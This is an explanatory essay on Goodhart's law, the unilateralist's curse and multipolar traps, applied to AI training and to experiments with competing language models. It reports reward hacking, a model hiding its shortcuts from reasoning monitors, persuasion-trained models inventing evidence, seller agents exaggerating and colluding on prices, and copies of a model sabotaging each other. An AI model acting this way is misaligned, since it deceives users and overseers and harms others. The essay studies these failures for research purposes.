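The winner's curse has the same cause. In an auction for an oil tract, many bidders estimate the value of a single tract, whereas the foundation estimates the value of many projects. The bidders' estimates differ only in their errors, so the highest estimate has the largest upward error. The project the foundation picks is at least better than most, but picking the most optimistic bidder doesn't select a more valuable tract, because every bidder is valuing the same one.

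The unilateralist's curse combines this selection effect with the power of any one agent to act alone. If a hundred agents assess the same harmful initiative, their estimates of its value will vary by the same amount whether or not any of them can carry it out. The highest estimate determines the outcome only when any one of them can go ahead without the others, just as the highest bid determines who wins an auction.

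Like bidders and would-be unilateralists, the foundation should lower its estimates, and by more when the errors are larger. Bidders and unilateralists should also make a larger correction when there are more rivals or fellow agents. The foundation, however, should halve its scores regardless of how many projects apply, because the winner's score already reflects the number of applicants.

### When more selection does harm

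Whether stricter selection eventually stops helping depends largely on how common very large errors are. They are extremely rare in a normal distribution but much more common in a heavy-tailed one, such as a power law, where doubling the size of an error only divides its frequency by a fixed number.

Suppose half of all candidates are good (value 1) and half are bad (value 0). Each candidate's score is its value plus an independent error. The table shows what share of the candidates scoring above the cut-off are good, for three kinds of error: normal with a standard deviation of 1, exponential with a mean of 1, and a power law in which the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*³ (for *x* ≥ 1).

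| Cut-off | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 11 | nearly 100% | 73% | 57% |

To pass the cut-off, a bad candidate needs an error 1 larger than a good candidate does. With normal errors, that extra unit divides the chance of passing by a larger and larger factor as the cut-off rises. With exponential errors, it always divides the chance by about 2.7. With power-law errors, it matters less and less. For example, at a cut-off of 2, a bad candidate needs an error of 2, twice what a good one needs. At a cut-off of 11, they need 11 and 10, so being good hardly helps, and nearly everyone who passes does so because of an extremely large error.

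*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves similar results for candidates whose values lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the average value of those selected rises and then levels off as selection becomes stricter, which the paper calls a weak Goodhart's law. With power-law errors, the average rises, then falls back to where it would have been without any selection. The paper calls this a strong Goodhart's law because further selection does harm.

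They also suggest a rough limit on selection when errors follow a power law. If the correlation between measure and goal is ρ among all candidates, the fraction selected should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1). This means keeping at least about half the candidates when the correlation is 0.9, and at least the top 14% when it is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which few real measures are likely to reach.

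But this limit can be far too strict when value can also be extremely high. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, both value and errors follow power laws and the measure is almost perfectly correlated with the goal. The rough limit would be selecting one candidate in 256, but selection becomes harmful only at about one in four million. If value has a heavier tail than the errors, an extreme score most likely reflects extreme value, and the measure gets more reliable as selection becomes stricter.

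### When errors depend on value

These results assume that the errors have nothing to do with the candidates' true values. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. They distinguish four outcomes as the cut-off rises:

- No Goodhart effect: the measure stays informative among the top scorers, and the goal approaches its maximum.
- Benign: the measure stops distinguishing between the top scorers, but the goal still approaches its maximum.
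- Weak: the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: the goal falls to its minimum.

This definition of "strong" is narrower than the one from 2024. The power-law case in the table above is strong under the 2024 definition, because stricter selection eventually does harm, but only weak under this one, because the share of good candidates falls back to 50% rather than to zero.

Majka and El-Mhamdi find that normally distributed values and errors produce the benign outcome, even if the two are related, as long as value varies more than the errors do. Let *a* be the variance of the values, *b* the variance of the errors and *c* their covariance, which is negative if worse candidates tend to have larger errors in their favour. Above a high cut-off *m*, the average value is then about

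*m*(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

If the variances are equal and the covariance is zero, this gives half of *m*, as in the foundation's case. The condition that value varies more than the errors matters because it keeps *a* + *c* above zero. Suppose instead that *a* is 1, *b* is 4 and *c* is −1.5. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates again scores 3.55 on average, but its average value is −0.89, so the foundation would do better to choose at random, even though the tails are thin. Advertisements for medicines would be this kind of measure if the makers of the worst medicines made the boldest claims.

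Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example of the strong outcome, in which the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest when the value is close to zero. In one version, doubling the cut-off divides the average value of the selected candidates by four. This average falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, whereas a heavier tail makes the outcome worse when errors and values are independent.

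Errors can depend on value in this way when a system changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a service that recommends content and adjusts to a user's feedback, while the user's tastes drift towards whatever the service has shown. They rated 100,000 settings for how strongly the service reacts, once using the user's actual tendency to drift and once using an underestimate of it. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest mistaken rating, 61,099, had a correct rating of only 986. The highest correct rating for any setting was 56,539.

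### Proxies in AI training

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. The score is a proxy for what people actually want. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that optimising too hard for this proxy can eventually make the answers worse by a more accurate standard. This happens both when developers train a model to get higher scores and when they generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one.

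*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example in which a model can give three answers to a question:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Trick | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model ranks the good answer above the mediocre one, and the trick is rare, so the scores look useful. But the reward model overvalues a superficial feature of the trick, so the trick gets the highest score.

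With these numbers, a single answer has an average quality of 0.74. If developers generate four answers and keep the one with the highest score, the average quality rises to 0.84, because at least one of the four is usually good and the trick seldom appears. The average score of the kept answer keeps rising as they generate more, but its average quality falls to 0.81 with ten answers. With nineteen or more, it is lower than with no selection, and with a hundred it is 0.47, because the trick is nearly always among them.

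This example has only three possible scores, so it has no heavy tail. It is closer to the extremal variant, in which selection reaches cases where the proxy is wrong. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimisation pushes a model towards kinds of answer that were uncommon in the reward model's training data, and whose scores depend mostly on superficial features.

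Heavy-tailed errors in the reward model could make the problem worse. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, hoping to limit the damage. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get arbitrarily high scores under such a penalty without being any more useful than the original. If the errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty lets the best model become arbitrarily useful. The reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may not. The three answers and the medicine advertisements show that light-tailed errors can still cause failure if they favour bad candidates.

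*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves more generally that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But the paper also proves that, even with little information about the goal, there is a proxy that improves on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. It calls this result Goldilocks' law. The best number of answers in the example, four, reflects the same trade-off.

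### When many agents affect the same measure

All these failures can happen to a single decision-maker with a poor measure. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes five more that require several agents.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Agents together push a system past a limit that none of them would reach alone | Fleets in different regions each fish moderately, and the shared stock collapses |
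| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals waste effort competing | Scientists apply for grants instead of doing research |
| Adversarial optimisation | An agent exploits another agent's incomplete picture of the system | Traders provoke others into buying, then profit from the change in price |
| Input spoofing and filtering | An agent supplies false evidence or hides true evidence | Sellers post fake reviews |
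| Goal co-option | An agent takes control of a system that another relies on | An attacker changes the labels on training data |

Only the first two are naturally collective action failures. In the other three, one agent usually gains what another loses, although everyone may end up worse off if all agents act this way.

Accidental steering can occur even when agents are unselfish. In one of Manheim's models, each agent controls one quantity and tries to increase it. Their shared goal improves as the total rises to a threshold and becomes strongly negative beyond it. Suppose there are ten agents and the threshold is 100. If each raises its own quantity to 10, the shared goal gains 100. If each then goes from 10 to 11, every agent's own measure improves by 10%, but the total reaches 110 and the shared goal falls to 110 below its starting point. As in the unilateralist's curse, the agents mean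 well but lack information, but here no single agent does the damage, and each would stop if it could see the total.

Even simple agents can produce absurd results when they react to each other. Manheim mentions two pricing programs on Amazon that raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. If one program matches its rival's price and the other charges 25% more than its rival, a $100 book will cost more than $10 million after 52 rounds.

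Coordination failures arise when agents compete for a fixed resource and spend on the competition what they could have put to better use. Suppose ten laboratories share a fund worth 100 in proportion to the effort each puts into its applications, and each cares only about its own gain. At the Nash equilibrium, each spends effort worth 9 to win 10. If they all halved their effort, they would win the same shares and each would keep 5.5 instead of 1. But a laboratory that cut its effort alone would lose more funding than it saved. The applications are supposed to show which research deserves the money, yet the laboratories spend effort worth 90% of the fund competing on that measure. This is the kind of multipolar trap Alexander describes.

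### Laboratories selected for publications

Competition on a measure can also change the competitors. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath simulated this in 2016 with a population of 100 laboratories. The laboratories test hypotheses, most of which are false, and earn credit for publications. Laboratories that put in more effort get fewer false positives (results that seem to confirm a false hypothesis) but complete fewer studies. From time to time an old laboratory closes, and one with a lot of credit founds a new laboratory, which inherits the founder's methods with small random changes.

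In the simulation, less careful laboratories publish more and therefore have more successors, so average effort falls and a growing share of published findings is false. This happens even though nobody cheats or tries to do bad science. Smaldino and McElreath also let laboratories repeat one another's studies and penalised those whose results did not hold up. This slowed the decline but did not stop it.

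Carelessness can greatly increase the share of positive results that are wrong. Suppose that one hypothesis in ten is true, and that studies give positive results for 80% of the true hypotheses and 5% of the false ones. Of 1,000 hypotheses, 80 true and 45 false ones then get positive results, so 36% of the positive results are wrong. If carelessness raises the 5% to 50%, 450 false hypotheses get positive results. The laboratories then have more than four times as many positive results to publish, but 85% of them are wrong.

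Alexander described science as stuck with mediocre methods, but the simulation shows how methods could get steadily worse, by the same process that removes art from his island of rats, with publication counts in place of food. It also shows that honesty is not enough to protect a measure when careers depend on it. It does not prove that real science has declined in this way, because real laboratories also depend on their reputations, and funders can change what they reward. Manheim notes a more general model by Braganza in which agents want to serve a shared goal as well as beat one another on a metric, and their new strategies can still combine to subvert the goal.

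### Keeping a measure out of the competition

In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim recommends imagining how people could cheat on a measure before adopting it. He also suggests using several measures, choosing among them at random, keeping them secret, or deciding on them only after the work is done. These methods make it harder to aim at the measure, but people may consider a secret measure unfair, and they can't improve their work in response to a target they don't know.

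Google's safety report on its AI model Gemini 4 Argon describes a case in which training put pressure on a useful measure. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is taking shortcuts, such as passing a test without solving the problem. To estimate how training affected the reasoning itself, Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model.

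Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by about 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

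Anyone who judged the run by the written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because the pressure changed what the model wrote about its shortcuts without stopping it from taking them. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention shortcuts less, but not that it caused the increase in shortcuts.

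## Experiments with competing and cooperating language models

Researchers can put language models into situations like the prisoner's dilemma, repeat each situation hundreds of times, and read the reasoning the models produce before they act. The results are evidence about how particular models behave, which matters because companies are starting to let models sell, negotiate and work in teams. The results are weaker evidence about the theories, because a model trained on thousands of descriptions of a game may reproduce the textbook strategy from its training data.

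### Training a model to please an audience

The best-known of these experiments, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), takes its name from Alexander's essay. El and Zou trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. For each of 1,024 real electronics products, a model wrote two sales pitches. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, read both pitches and each chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the model's reasoning behind it. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The election task used biographies of real congressional candidates, and the social media task used news articles. El and Zou prompted the models to stay faithful to the source material.

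El and Zou measured misbehaviour by having another model, GPT-4o, check each message. A message counted as disinformation if it contained numbers that were not in the source. For example, one trained model wrote that a bombing in Pakistan had killed 80 people, when the article gave the toll as at least 78. A message counted as populism if it used charged phrases such as "take back". These tests are narrow, since a false story with no new numbers would not count as disinformation. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 88 of 100 sampled messages.

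The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3%" means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests with the untrained one. Total sales could not rise, because each customer had to buy one of the two products. The increases in misbehaviour, by contrast, are relative to the untrained model's rate, which was usually low.

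| Headline gain | Headline harm | Rate of misbehaviour before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, 6.3 points (Llama, first method) | Misrepresentation, +14.0% (Llama, second method) | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Votes, 4.9 points (Llama, second method) | Disinformation, +22.3% (Qwen, first method) | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| | Populism, +12.5% (Qwen, first method) | 26.69% → 30.01% |
| Engagement, 7.5 points (Qwen, second method) | Disinformation, +188.6% (Qwen, second method) | 1.66% → 4.79% |
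| | Encouraging unsafe acts, +16.3% (Qwen, second method) | 1.60% → 1.86% |

The gain and harm figures come from the same trained model only for social media. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points in sales misrepresented products just 5.7% more often. The one that gained 4.9 points in votes produced 26.2% more disinformation, so combining figures from different models does not always exaggerate the harm.

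The sales result is the weakest, since an increase from 2.28% to 2.60% is three or four extra misleading pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o graded the pitches three times, and in two of them the trained and untrained models both scored 2.54%. The social media result is much firmer, since posts with invented numbers rose from about 17 to 49 and the three gradings nearly agreed. But Llama's rate of such posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5% after the same training.

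The results also depend on the audience. The simulated customers and voters were originally characters with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again learned to win, but misbehaviour rose in fewer comparisons (13 of 20, against 18 of 20 with the characters). Misrepresentation and populism rose in every comparison with both audiences. With the demographic audience, election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

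Thirty-eight human participants also compared pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models. They preferred the trained model's in 56.2% of 925 choices, very close to the simulated result, so the simulation predicted persuasiveness well, at least for sales. It did not show how people would react if they found out that a pitch was false, because the simulated customers saw only the pitches and could not return a product or warn anyone else. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims.

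### Is competition the cause?

Language Log comments that the evolutionary forces in Alexander's essay apply to AI agents "in exactly the same way". El and Zou's experiment does not test this, because during training each draft competed only with another draft from the same model. No honest seller went out of business, and no model had to cheat to keep up with a rival.

The experiments lack a control in which the models are trained on randomly chosen pitches, which would show how much misbehaviour comes from the extra training itself. Qwen's sales results suggest that this matters. After the first method of training, Qwen misrepresented products 57% more often but won only 50.1% of its contests, so the increase in misrepresentation came with almost no gain in wins.

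The other control would train a model to persuade without any competitor. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) did roughly this with records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London. A small model played the prosecutor and had to rely on a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played a juror who initially thought conviction was only 10% likely to be right. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief moved. Before training, the prosecutor invented about one piece of evidence per trial, and after 100 training steps it invented more than six.

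So a judge who can be persuaded by false claims is enough to produce this kind of dishonesty, even without competition. That makes the result look more like Goodhart's law than a multipolar trap. Competition could still explain why companies would choose to train models this way.

The models made some of these false claims by mistake, because training also made them worse at recognising when their own claims were false. But when Wei and colleagues trained models to spot such claims almost perfectly, the models used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics as before. Instructions about acceptable tactics helped at first, but the effect faded with further training. Penalising bad tactics cut their number by more than half but made the models considerably less persuasive.

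### Sellers in a market for real tools

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up to El and Zou's work, but involves no training. Tang and colleagues set up markets in which AI agents sold real data-gathering tools to other AI agents. Ten tools competed on each of two platforms, Amazon and Instagram. To find out a product's price, for instance, a buyer chose a tool from short descriptions. Before every round, each seller could rewrite its tool's description, with the sole instruction to get selected more often. Tang and colleagues had already run every tool on every question, so they knew which claims were true.

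Sellers claimed more and more in their descriptions under all five models, including things the tools usually could not do. With four of the models the exaggeration was mild, and buyers found answers about as often as before. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, about half the claims in the final descriptions had no support in the sample output the seller had seen. The sellers also copied one another until buyers could not tell the tools apart and mostly took whichever was listed first. On Amazon, buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random. The best tool's share of the choices fell from about 63% to 11%.

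The incentive was the same in every market, so it alone did not determine how far the race went. This is encouraging, but it only partly tests Alexander's argument, because all ten sellers in a market used the same model, while real vendors could switch to whichever model won the most customers. Tools that answered almost nothing won at most 18 of the 7,200 choices in any market with mild exaggeration, and between 867 and 1,926 in the markets with severe exaggeration. A market that mixed honest and dishonest models would show whether the honest ones lose customers to the dishonest ones.

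When Tang and colleagues added one sentence asking sellers to claim only what their tools returned, Gemini's exaggeration became mild. A vendor who profits from exaggeration has little reason to add that sentence, but a marketplace could publish its own records of what each tool delivers. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) found that combining reputations with warrants, a form of guarantee, cut deception to nearly zero when sellers faced high fees or financial distress, but not during a price war.

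In the bidding experiments of *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents deceived more than 84% of the time without any encouragement. Explicit permission to deceive led them to make more false claims, but they did not win more often.

Sellers can also harm buyers by avoiding a price war. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, while those without one watched the public listings and matched prices to the penny.

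### Paying to protect a partner

In economics, moral hazard in teams arises when useful effort is a burden to the person making it, is hard to observe and mostly benefits someone else. The economist Bengt Holmström showed how it can lead team members to do too little. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turned this into a game for AI agents. Each agent has to choose among several options, one of which is unsafe, and only its partner can find out which. An agent can answer an easy question of its own for a reward of 0.35, or it can give up that reward and lose a further *k* to check its partner's options and post a warning.

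In the most controlled version, the partner follows a script, and checking guarantees a team success worth 1 in total. If the agent receives a share α of that, checking pays when

α > 0.35 + *k*

At a cost of 0.10, for example, the agent needs at least 45% of the team's reward to break even. Below the threshold, checking still benefits the group but costs the agent more than it gains. Malenfant varied the share and the cost over 3,015 decisions per model. Three models switched close to the predicted point:

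| Model | Average error in the threshold | Checks just below it | Checks at it | Checks just above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 3% | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

Opus fits the theory less well than its small error suggests, because it checked in 46% of the cases where checking did not improve its own payoff. Claude Fable 5 did so in 98% of them. Both models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so they understood the incentive but often did not act on it. In their explanations, they sometimes accepted the loss to protect their partner.

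The full game, without a script, contains two of the standard dilemmas if the agents split the team reward equally. Each agent gets 0.65 − *k* if both check and 0.35 if neither does. An agent that skips the check while its partner warns it gets 0.50. The game is therefore a stag hunt when *k* is below 0.15 and a prisoner's dilemma when *k* is between 0.15 and 0.30. Sol checked 99% of the time when *k* was 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4% at 0.40. It stopped roughly where checking no longer helped the pair, well after the point where a selfish agent would have stopped. The game's score is an average over both agents, which may have encouraged Sol to keep checking. Fable was generous with a scripted partner, but in the full game it checked only 6% of the time when *k* was 0.15, and its teams never succeeded at any value of *k*.

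Malenfant also used an automatic method to improve the models' instructions. With the new instructions, Muse Spark 1.1's team success rose from 22% to 100%, while its rate of checking fell from 51% to 0.3%. The unsafe option had always looked the most valuable, and the new instructions exploited this pattern. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern, and to zero when he reversed it. As Goodhart's law predicts, team success stopped being a reasonable measure of cooperation once the method optimised it.

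### Third players, messages and a known end

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) studied conflict with a game that has the same ranking of outcomes as the prisoner's dilemma. In each period, agents choose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games of every version, 320 in all. The last column shows the number of agents that attacked in the final period.

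| Version | Games ending in war | Agents that attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 49% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81% | 62% |
| Two agents with public messages | 43% | 26% |
| Two agents told there are ten periods | 100% | 83% |

A third player makes war more likely even if nobody becomes more aggressive, because one more player could start it. In the unilateralist's curse, an extra member makes a harmful initiative more likely for the same reason. But individual agents also attacked more often in three-player games, so the extra player cannot be the whole explanation. Sonnet started no wars in two-player games of unknown length, but 30% of its three-player games ended in war.

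The effect of messages is harder to interpret. Chupilkin credits them with building trust, but agents could not read one another's messages until the second period, and 33 of the 34 wars in that version began in the first. Nearly all of the reduction in war therefore happened before any agent had read a message. Agents may have held back because they knew they would be able to talk, or the description of the channel may have made the game sound friendlier.

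Language models can fail to cooperate even when they can communicate. Anthropic found this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where its agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which ruined their results.

When agents knew the game would last ten periods, every model went to war in every game, usually immediately. Many explained this by backward induction: attacking is best in the last period, so there is no peace left to protect in the ninth, and so on back to the first. By contrast, the two colleagues who played Flood and Dresher's hundred rounds sometimes cooperated. Across all versions of the game, the models differed greatly, with 96% of GPT-5's games ending in war compared with 33% of Sonnet's.

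### Teams of individually well-behaved agents

Agents that share a goal can still produce worse results together than alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, compared single agents with teams built from the same model on twelve tasks. Ten tasks asked for business proposals in situations where American regulators had accused real companies of breaking the law. One of these was to raise a bank's profits from lending. The other two tasks asked for software that recommends news and software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

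Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics, which another model scored against Anthropic's published principles. For business proposals, teams scored 0.48 lower on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about 22% of the gap. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, also rated the teams' proposals less ethical, at 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents.

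Because the work was divided, an agent that was asked only for financial projections rarely considered who might get hurt. Some agents did object, but their colleagues ignored them and stopped emailing them. When an agent works alone, its refusal ends the project, whereas a team carries on with its willing members.

The problem varies with the model and the task. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared for the business proposals and the sepsis task but stayed the same size for news recommendations. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 Mini. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5 Mini's teams had trouble following instructions.

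Agents with incompatible instructions behaved much worse. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. All the models it tested began to sabotage their rivals, for example by disabling accounts or running scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs. Most conflicts between copies of the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had locked the others out. Once the agents realised they had conflicting orders, many apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide.

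### One cooperative agent among five

Good behaviour may also spread through a group. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, tested this with teams of five agents that discuss and vote on whether to cooperate with another team. Each team gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gets 6 and the other gets −6. Some rounds multiply these payoffs. Teams of unmodified Qwen3-14B agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Hsing and colleagues then trained one agent, which they call a seed, on another model's arguments for cooperation. Teams with one seed and four unmodified agents cooperated 62.2% of the time.

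The seed's own vote explains part of this increase. When the seed could state its choice but not argue for it, teams cooperated 38% of the time. Its vote and bare recommendation therefore account for about 13 of the 37 percentage points, and its arguments account for the other 24. One seed also raised cooperation from about 65% to 92% in teams of Llama agents, though these tests used only five games per scenario. Mistral agents were harder to persuade.

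Cooperating can leave a team worse off. If the other team keeps defecting, a team that starts to cooperate sees its payoff fall from −3 to −6, although the total for both teams rises from −6 to 0. The training data favoured agents that kept cooperating whatever their opponents did, so a seed is closer to an unconditional cooperator than to a reciprocator.

Hsing and colleagues also tested the trained model in Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents must trade food to survive. With the trained model, 91.5% of encounters led to a completed trade, compared with 21.6% for the unmodified model. Because all 100 agents in the trained population had the training, the result shows that the cooperative behavior carries over to a new setting, but it doesn't show that one trained agent can spread it there.

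### Have the models simply read the theory?

Some models respond more to a game's wording than to its payoffs. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models cooperated nearly every time when the choices were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", even when the payoffs changed. When the choices were called "Circle" and "Square", all four models tested mixed the two inconsistently. One of them increased its cooperation from 2% to 100% when the same payoffs were presented as a neutral task instead of a famous game.

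Changing the cover story is therefore a basic check. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compares neutral, moral and risk-based descriptions of the same prisoner's dilemma, and also varies how models see the record of earlier rounds. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) goes further and changes the payoffs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating is always best. A model that still defects is repeating the familiar answer instead of responding to the new payoffs.

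Chupilkin's result for games with a known end is especially open to this doubt, because backward induction in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is a standard textbook exercise and the models cited it by name. Their written reasoning does not resolve the doubt, because a model's reasoning can leave out what the model is doing. In the Google training run, a model mentioned shortcuts less often in its reasoning while taking more of them.

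The sabotage and the exaggerated tool descriptions are harder to explain as recitation, since nobody presented those tasks as games. They are good evidence about the models involved, though not about people or states. Malenfant's threshold is also unlikely to come from memory, because it changed across nine different costs. But the threshold is just the point at which checking becomes worthwhile, which the models could work out from the payoffs they knew. Sol's accuracy shows that it can follow a given incentive, but this doesn't test Holmström's theory, which is about whether people actually follow theirs.

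## The models applied to competition between AI developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition between AI developers might affect safety. In the model, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

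A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much ground as the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If µ is 4, it gains a quarter of that gap.

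### Two teams

Suppose there are two teams and neither knows how capable either of them is. In a symmetric equilibrium both choose the same *s*, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the half of all races that the team would have won anyway, or ε/2. At the equilibrium the two are equal:

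*se*/µ = 1/2, so *s* = µ/(2*e*)

(If this comes to more than 1, both teams take full precautions.) When µ and *e* are both 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team then has a 25% chance of building a successful AI. Each would have a 50% chance if both took full precautions, so the equilibrium is Pareto-inferior, although neither team is mistaken about anything.

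With *n* teams, each wins only one race in *n*, so it has less to lose by being careless. The expected loss from the cut falls to ε/*n*, the equilibrium becomes *s* = µ/(*en*), and five teams face an 80% chance of disaster. Lower enmity makes teams more careful, and two teams take full precautions if *e* is 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, merging teams, and steering research towards methods that offer little reward for recklessness.

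### Knowing more can make the race more dangerous

If each of two teams knows its own capability *x* but not its rival's, the equilibrium is *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), so stronger teams take more precautions. But a strong team that gives up part of its lead for safety ends up closer to a weaker rival. When *e* is 1, the range of scores halves, and any small cut in precautions wins twice as many extra races as it would if scores covered the full range.

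If every team's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead and *e* is 1. If the leader sets its precautions *s* at 0.5, the second team can overtake it by setting its own just below 0.4. That gives the second team nearly a 40% chance of success, when it would otherwise have none. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its precautions to 0.1, because the second team could then win only by taking no precautions at all. In general, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

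The formulas give these chances of disaster when *e* is 1:

| µ | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Making all capabilities public is sometimes safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 42% in the public case and 56% in the private case. Adding teams can also reduce the risk in the private case when capability matters a great deal. At µ = 10 and *e* = 1, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five is seldom weak.

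The dangerous information is about capability, so this is not a general argument for secrecy. Teams that wanted to agree on more precautions would need to know what precautions the others were taking, which is separate from knowing their capability.

The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *ai arms race* doubts this, because a team may need some kinds of safety to make its AI useful in the real world. If a more useful product makes up for half of the slowdown, two teams with µ and *e* at 1 will take full precautions, but five teams will still run a 60% risk.

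### How safety research can add to the risk

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Later studies of NASCAR racing found especially strong evidence of this "risk compensation". AI developers may behave similarly. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it more reliable, which may make a company comfortable releasing a more capable one. Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and others have studied this effect in models with several competing firms, and Guest and co-authors (2023) call it the "dangerous valley problem".

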